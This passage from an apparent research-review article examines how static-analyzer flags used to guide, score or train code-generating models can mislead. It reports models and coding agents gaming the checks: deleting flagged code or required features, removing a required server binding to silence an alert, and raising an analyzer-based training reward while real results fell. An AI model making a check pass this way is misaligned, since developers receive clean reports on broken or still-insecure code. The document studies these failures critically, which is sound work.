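- A list of findings can draw the agent back to the places where another tool has already looked, so it may miss other types of flaw.
- Findings contain assumptions about which data is trusted and which sanitizers work. An agent that starts from them may only confirm or dismiss each one instead of investigating.
- If the agent starts from another tool's findings, its developers can't easily tell what it found by itself.

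The post's main example is an application that checks a web address against a list of approved patterns and then decodes it. An analyzer can detect the check, but the decoded address may no longer match what the check approved. Codex Security tries to break such a check by writing small tests for the relevant code.

Codex Security begins with a threat model of the repository. According to OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, it then searches for possible flaws, tries to validate each one and checks whether an attacker could realistically reach it. The report lists the evidence and any gaps in the proof. OpenAI's *FAQ* states that a finding remains "unvalidated" if the product can't reproduce it, and that engineers can see what it tried. A first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large repository.

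The case for running fast rules first is also strong. Bandit and Semgrep scanned 1,355 samples in about the time a language model needs for one or two. Semgrep also found that a model has higher recall when it examines locations selected by static analysis, which conflicts with OpenAI's first reason, although both companies have a commercial interest in their position. OpenAI says that early findings can help with narrow, known types of bug, and that Codex Security complements static analysis rather than replacing it.

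OpenAI's reasons are most convincing for an agent that searches a large repository for unusual flaws. They matter less for a check of short generated programs, where the model can read all the code. The third reason mainly concerns people who evaluate the agent, and they could run it once without the findings. But the first reason applies to any process that tests only flagged programs. Such a process would have skipped the 83 samples with clean scans in which Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed exploitable flaws.

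### A cascade of 1,000 programs

An invented example shows how a sequence of checks removes false flags but also loses correct ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated programs are insecure. Pattern rules flag 80% of the insecure programs and 40% of the secure ones. A judge given the context then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones. Exploit tests confirm 70% of the remaining correct flags and, because some tests are faulty, 2% of the remaining false ones.

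| After this stage | Insecure programs still flagged | Secure programs still flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 160 | 320 | 33% | 80% |
| Context judge | 144 | 64 | 69% | 72% |
| Exploit tests | about 101 | about 1 | 99% | 50% |

Odds make the contribution of each stage easier to see. Before any check, the odds that a program is insecure are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Each stage multiplies the odds by the share of insecure programs it keeps divided by the share of secure programs it keeps:

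0.25 × (0.80 / 0.40) × (0.90 / 0.20) × (0.70 / 0.02) ≈ 79

Odds of 79 to 1 that a flag is correct correspond to a precision of about 99%. The rules only double the odds, while the judge multiplies them by 4.5 and the exploit tests multiply them by 35.

Recall cannot rise from one stage to the next, because no stage can recover a program that an earlier one dropped. Of the 99 insecure programs missing at the end, the rules missed 40, the judge dismissed 16 and the exploit tests failed to confirm 43. The exploit tests left 106 programs unconfirmed in total, so about 41% of those are insecure, twice the share among all 1,000 programs. Calling these 106 programs secure because the exploit failed would be a serious mistake, and a label like "unvalidated" is more accurate.

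The calculation assumes that, among secure programs and among insecure programs, passing one stage does not change the chance of passing the next. Real checks probably violate this assumption. Shell injection is easy for a rule to match and fairly easy to exploit, so the exploit tests might confirm more than 70% of what the rules found. If the same model serves as the judge and writes the exploits, the same misconception can cause errors in both stages. If the exploit tests wrongly confirmed 20% of the false flags that got past the judge, instead of 2%, about 13 false alarms would remain and precision would fall to 89%.

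Running exploit tests on all 1,000 programs, without the first two stages, would correctly confirm 140 insecure programs as vulnerable and wrongly confirm 16 secure ones, if the tests' error rates stayed the same without flags to guide them. Recall would rise from 50% to 70%, and precision would fall from 99% to 90%. At the average times in Pourleyli and colleagues' study, with one suspected weakness per program, the tests would take about 46 hours, compared with 17 for the cascade.

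A faster way to find out what the rules miss is to run exploit tests on a random sample of the programs they didn't flag. In this example, 40 of the 520 unflagged programs are insecure. Testing 100 of the 520 would take under five hours and turn up about seven that appear insecure. Two of those would probably be false alarms, so someone should check all seven by hand.

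## What happens when models are guided or scored by false flags

Developers often ignore false flags, but a language model that receives one tends to change the code. Some coding systems send every flag straight back to the model and ask it to try again.

Developers can also be part of this loop. If a benchmark counts flags, they will favor the prompts, repair methods and training data that lower the count. A flag can disappear because the code was really repaired, because it was rewritten in a form the rule doesn't match, or because a feature the task required was lost, and the analyzer's report looks equally clean in each case.

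### Steering a model with alerts

Lunghi and colleagues built a method called Steering that shows a model each alert while it is still writing:

1. After each new line, a control program runs Semgrep on the unfinished code, as long as the code parses.
2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the control program deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. It adds the alert to the end of the prompt, along with a recommendation for that rule. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
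4. The model continues from the last remaining line. If the same alert comes back, the model has to start again from the beginning.

The control program rolls back a solution at most five times, and stops sooner if a round would repeat an earlier prompt and code. If the alert is still there, the model finishes with the analyzer switched off.

To see what each rule achieved, Lunghi and colleagues compared the steered program with one that the same model wrote without guidance. They assigned the first label in this table that applied:

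| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Did nothing | The rule still fires, or the unguided program was already secure |
| Broke | The unguided program worked and the steered one doesn't |
| Already broken | The unguided program didn't work either |
| Silenced | The rule no longer fires and the program works, but it is still insecure |
| Solved | The rule no longer fires, and the program works and is secure |

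### The binding that the task required

On BaxBench, Semgrep flags the required 0.0.0.0 binding. In 83 cases, the rule interrupted a model that had produced a working application without guidance. In 79 of those cases, the model removed the binding, although the prompt told it to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance.

The effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's scores shows how misleading a security figure can be on its own:

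| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench | No guidance | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Working | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Working and safe | 38.9% | 28.6% |

With guidance, the share of exploited applications fell by almost a third. But among working applications, the exploits succeeded against 41% without guidance and 40% with it, so the working applications were hardly any safer. Guidance reduced the number of working applications that the exploits could break by about 19, and the number that they couldn't break by about 26.

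The label "Broke" misses much of this damage. For the binding rule, it covers only 38 cases across the three models, although the models removed the binding from 79 working applications. The order of the labels probably explains the gap. If an application was already secure, the label is "Did nothing", even if Steering made it unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues describe the "Broke" rate as an upper bound, because it counts any damage to a rule's program against that rule, but here the rate seems to be about half what it should be. DeepSeek alone lost a net 45 working applications on BaxBench, but only 32 of its cases have this label across all rules and all three benchmarks.

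Steering also makes it hard for a model to reject a false flag. If the model rewrites the required line, the control program deletes it again. The line can stay only if the model finishes the program with the analyzer switched off, and even then the guidance remains in the prompt. The recommendations, which GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for each rule, may add to the pressure on the model.

Results from a gentler method called Comment support this explanation. Comment rolls the code back similarly but then inserts a code comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and otherwise contains only the analyzer's message. With Comment, 68.3% of DeepSeek's applications worked, and Semgrep flagged 35.3% of them, compared with 34.1% without guidance. DeepSeek therefore seems to have mostly kept the binding. The two Qwen2.5 models had fewer flags with Comment than without guidance, so they may have complied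 more often.

### Fewer flags without more security

BaxBench's requirement makes it an extreme case. RiskyPy should suit analyzer guidance much better, because analyzers flag the solutions to its tasks. Lunghi and colleagues tested four analyzer-guided methods on RiskyPy with three models: Steering, Comment, and two versions of FDSP. In FDSP, a model turns an analyzer's report into candidate fixes and keeps repairing the program until the analyzer reports nothing.

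The table shows the percentage-point change compared with no guidance. The first number in each cell is for working programs with no flags, and the second is for working programs that the independent judge rates secure.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
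| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |

All 12 gains in working, unflagged programs are statistically significant. Only two of the 12 changes in working, secure programs are significant gains, and seven are losses. With only 73 tasks and an imperfect judge, the study could have missed some modest improvements in security, but it is unlikely to have missed any as large as the gains in unflagged programs.

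Some gap between the two numbers is inevitable, because about half of the flags on RiskyPy are false alarms, and removing a false alarm can't make a secure program more secure. But some of the programs that no longer have flags are still insecure. After FDSP with Semgrep, 48.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's solutions worked and had no flags, while only 30.1% worked and were secure. At least 38% of its working, unflagged programs were insecure by the judge's standard. A developer who chose a method by the share of working, unflagged programs would pick FDSP with Semgrep for both Qwen models, and would end up with slightly fewer secure programs than without it.

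DeepSeek's gains with Steering and FDSP are more encouraging. With Steering, the share of its working programs that were secure rose from 55% to 78%. Much of this improvement may not require an analyzer. With Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own code, 63.5% of DeepSeek's solutions both worked and were secure, compared with 64.4% for Steering, but Self-Refine used about ten times as many output tokens.

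### Where guidance helped

The results depend heavily on the rule. In each cell of this table, the first number is how many cases Steering solved and the second is how many it broke.

| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | 30 and 2 (of 99) | 9 and 6 (of 99) | 0 and 2 (of 33) |
| `eval` | 21 and 0 (of 33) | 2 and 23 (of 63) | 0 and 6 (of 19) |
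| `subprocess` with `shell=True` | 4 and 5 (of 45) | 1 and 3 (of 48) | 0 and 5 (of 18) |
| Server on 0.0.0.0 | 0 and 18 (of 78) | 0 and 13 (of 82) | 0 and 7 (of 27) |

Code flagged by the XML rule has a local fix: replacing the standard parser with a safer one that works almost the same way. Removing `eval` usually means rebuilding the code around it, which DeepSeek could do and the Qwen models mostly couldn't. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that systems should forward only alerts with a local, unambiguous fix. That seems sensible, although Qwen2.5-72B's net gain on the XML rule is only three cases out of 99.

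The `shell=True` rule, which flags call B, didn't produce a net gain for any of the three models. Call B is easy to repair, but a command that uses pipes or wildcards is harder, because the program has to connect the pipes or expand the wildcards itself.

Models don't always comply. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes or receives from a user, although many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged request in 53.4% of 73 cases. The conflict may have been easier to recognize here, because a program obviously can't download a page without requesting it, while a server on the loopback address looks complete. Some of these cases may not be deliberate refusals, though, because the label also covers programs that the model finished with the analyzer switched off.

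The study covers only single-file Python programs and three small or medium open-weight models, which worked without an agent's tools. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering, and six of those account for nearly all the cases.

### Deleting the flagged code

Deleting the code is the surest way to remove a flag, and Dai and colleagues found many examples of this when they tested four methods that are supposed to make models write more secure programs. In a later poster on the same work, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao date all four methods to 2023 and 2024.

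On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote 146 working programs that at least one of three analyzers flagged (calculated from the published percentages). Each method turned some of these into programs that had no flags but no longer worked. Dai and colleagues inspected the broken programs by hand.

| Method | Lost its flags and stopped working (of 146) | Share of these where the method had removed the flagged code |
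|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

In one case, CodeGuard+ left only the imports and the first line of the function in the program that creates a directory from outside input, so it may have destroyed working code to remove a false alarm.

Flags guided two of these methods. PromSec uses an analyzer's verdict to revise the code, and Dai and colleagues chose CodeGuard+'s security constraints according to the flags on the unmodified model's programs. SVEN and SafeCoder change the model through training, so they weren't deleting code in response to a flag. All four methods broke unflagged working programs at higher rates than flagged ones. SVEN, for example, broke 59% of the model's unflagged working programs and 47% of the flagged ones. General damage to the model may therefore explain many of the deletions. A benchmark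 that counts only flags would still record those deletions as security improvements.

Current coding agents delete code too. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave agents based on three Claude models 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with planted violations of the project's rules, such as a forbidden import. Many of the violations weren't security flaws, and the findings came from a commercial checker developed by Wynter's company. The table shows in how many of 125 runs the agent eliminated the violation by removing the new feature.

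| Model | No findings | Findings | Findings and a warning about deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The agents often deleted features even when there were no findings, so a general instruction to fix any problems seems to be enough to cause this. The warning prevented most of these deletions, but it covered only deleting whole files. In 21 other repairs, the agent kept the file but removed the behavior that the pull request had added.

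Nearly all of the checker's findings were real violations, so these runs don't show how agents respond to false flags. The closest evidence comes from five other pull requests with no planted defects. Haiku and Sonnet each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs after reading GitHub Copilot's review comments. Some of those edits may have been improvements, and both models also made needless edits in most runs where they saw no comments. The agents changed nothing when Wynter's checker reported nothing, but their instructions were also narrower.

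Missing flags can mislead an agent as well. In one pull request, four calls to a function needed the same fix, but the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs. Without the checker, it fixed all four calls every time.

### Scoring security and function together

A joint measure counts a program only if it both works and is secure. Dai and colleagues use two:

- Secure-Pass@k is the share of a model's top k programs for a task that pass every unit test and contain no vulnerabilities.
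- SAFE@k also gives partial credit to programs that pass some of the tests.

SAFE@k = (1/k) × Σ secureᵢ × (e^(pᵢ) − 1) / (e − 1)

Here secureᵢ is 1 if program i is secure and 0 if it isn't, and pᵢ is the share of unit tests it passes. The exponential makes the credit grow faster as pᵢ approaches 1, so a program that passes half the tests gets 0.38 instead of 0.50.

Dai and colleagues count a program as secure if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all report nothing. Suppose a benchmark uses the same rule, with Bandit at its most sensitive setting, and one of its tasks is to write a function that reports whether nginx is running. The task has four unit tests, and a model writes four programs for it.

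| Program | Tests passed | Flagged | Secure-Pass | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `systemctl` through `asyncio` | 4 | no | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a bug | 3 | no | 0 | 0.65 |
| Call A | 4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Empty function | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.41 |

A score based on flags alone would be 0.75 and would rank the empty function above call A. The joint measures correctly give the empty function no credit, but they also give none to call A, which works and is as safe as the first program. The first program runs the same command through a library that Bandit's process rules don't cover. SAFE also scores the program with the bug higher than call A.

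A joint measure can't correct errors in its security half. Let w be the share of programs that work, s the share of those that are secure, r the check's recall and q its false positive rate. The measured score is then

w × [s × (1 − q) + (1 − s) × (1 − r)]

while the true score is w × s. If 90% of a model's programs work, all of those are secure, and the check falsely flags 40% of them, the model scores 54% instead of 90%. It could raise its score by avoiding documented system calls, without becoming any more secure.

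On BaxBench, the choice of security test reversed the conclusion about steering DeepSeek. Steering slightly raised the share of its applications that worked and had no flags, from 43.3% to 44.8%. When security was tested with exploits instead, steering lowered the joint score for function and security by 10.3 points.

Joint measures are still a big improvement on separate scores. When Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 Turbo on BigCodeBench, Bandit's security score rose from 75% to 85%, but the share of programs that passed every test fell from 51% to 32%. Secure-Pass@1 fell from 32% to 24% and SAFE@1 from 0.44 to 0.38. (The paper describes the drop in SAFE@1 as 28%, but its own figures give 14%.)

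### Training on an analyzer's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. If an analyzer supplies part of the reward, its mistakes can affect what code the model learns to write.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts points for Bandit findings, including risky uses of `eval` and `subprocess`. The training tasks are competitive programming problems, where programs read text and print an answer. These programs rarely need to start another process, so a false flag on `subprocess` would do little harm during training. But a model that learned to avoid `subprocess` might also avoid it in system administration scripts that need it.

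Other researchers try to stop models from earning the reward with useless code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) notes that empty code "would always be 'safe'". Its reward therefore also penalizes large differences in length and structure between each new program and one from the original model. This should discourage deletion, but it probably wouldn't prevent the damage on BaxBench, because changing 0.0.0.0 to 127.0.0.1 barely affects a program's length or structure.

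Le and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with different security rewards. Unit tests supplied half of the reward in every case. The table shows the share of programs that were correct and secure according to tests not used in training.

| Source of the security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| FALCON, which runs attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
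| Both | 57.3% | 70.9% |

With the analyzer alone, the smaller model's reward kept rising during training while its result on the separate tests eventually fell. The experiment doesn't show whether false flags or missed flaws were responsible. Because of concerns about false flags, Le and colleagues withheld FALCON's security reward only after an attack had visibly succeeded. They expected wrong penalties to push the model toward "over-defensive, less functional solutions".

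The last row suggests that an analyzer's verdicts can still help in training if they are paired with something more reliable. But Le and colleagues developed FALCON themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Fix the flag or justify the code

Removing false flags before the model sees them can reduce the damage. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that improved queries for Java removed 409 of 500 false alerts and kept seven of eight correct ones. Even so, 91 of the 98 remaining alerts would be false, and a model that acted on all of them would make 13 needless changes for every useful one.

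Testing each change is another safeguard. The loop in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) reruns a security test and all functional tests after every repair. Functional tests would catch the missing binding if they connect from outside the container, as BaxBench's do, but tests that run inside the container would probably pass.

Lunghi and colleagues propose letting models contest a flag. The model would have to fix the flagged code or justify it by citing the part of the specification that requires it. The table shows how this might work for some of the examples above.

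| Flagged code | Possible justification | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Server on 0.0.0.0 | The specification requires this address | Accept it |
| Call B on a public status page | The task requires a ping | Reject it, because the ping doesn't need a shell |
| Call A | The task requires the server's status, but doesn't mention `subprocess` | Accept it, because all the arguments are fixed |
| Page that runs any command a visitor types | The task requires exactly this | Ask the person who wrote the task |

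The specification isn't enough to justify call A, because it rarely names the library to use. The model should also be able to cite the library's documentation and show that the program meets the conditions for safe use. In the last row, the specification supports the code but the danger is still real, so the flag should stay even if the justification is valid.

Nobody seems to have tested the proposal, and a model could convincingly justify leaving a real vulnerability in place. A program could check that a quoted requirement appears in the specification, but someone would still have to judge whether that requirement makes the flagged line necessary. A first experiment could rerun Steering on BaxBench with this option and count how many of the 83 bindings the model keeps. It should also include real vulnerabilities such as call B, because a model that justified every flag would keep all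 83 bindings without fixing any of the vulnerabilities.
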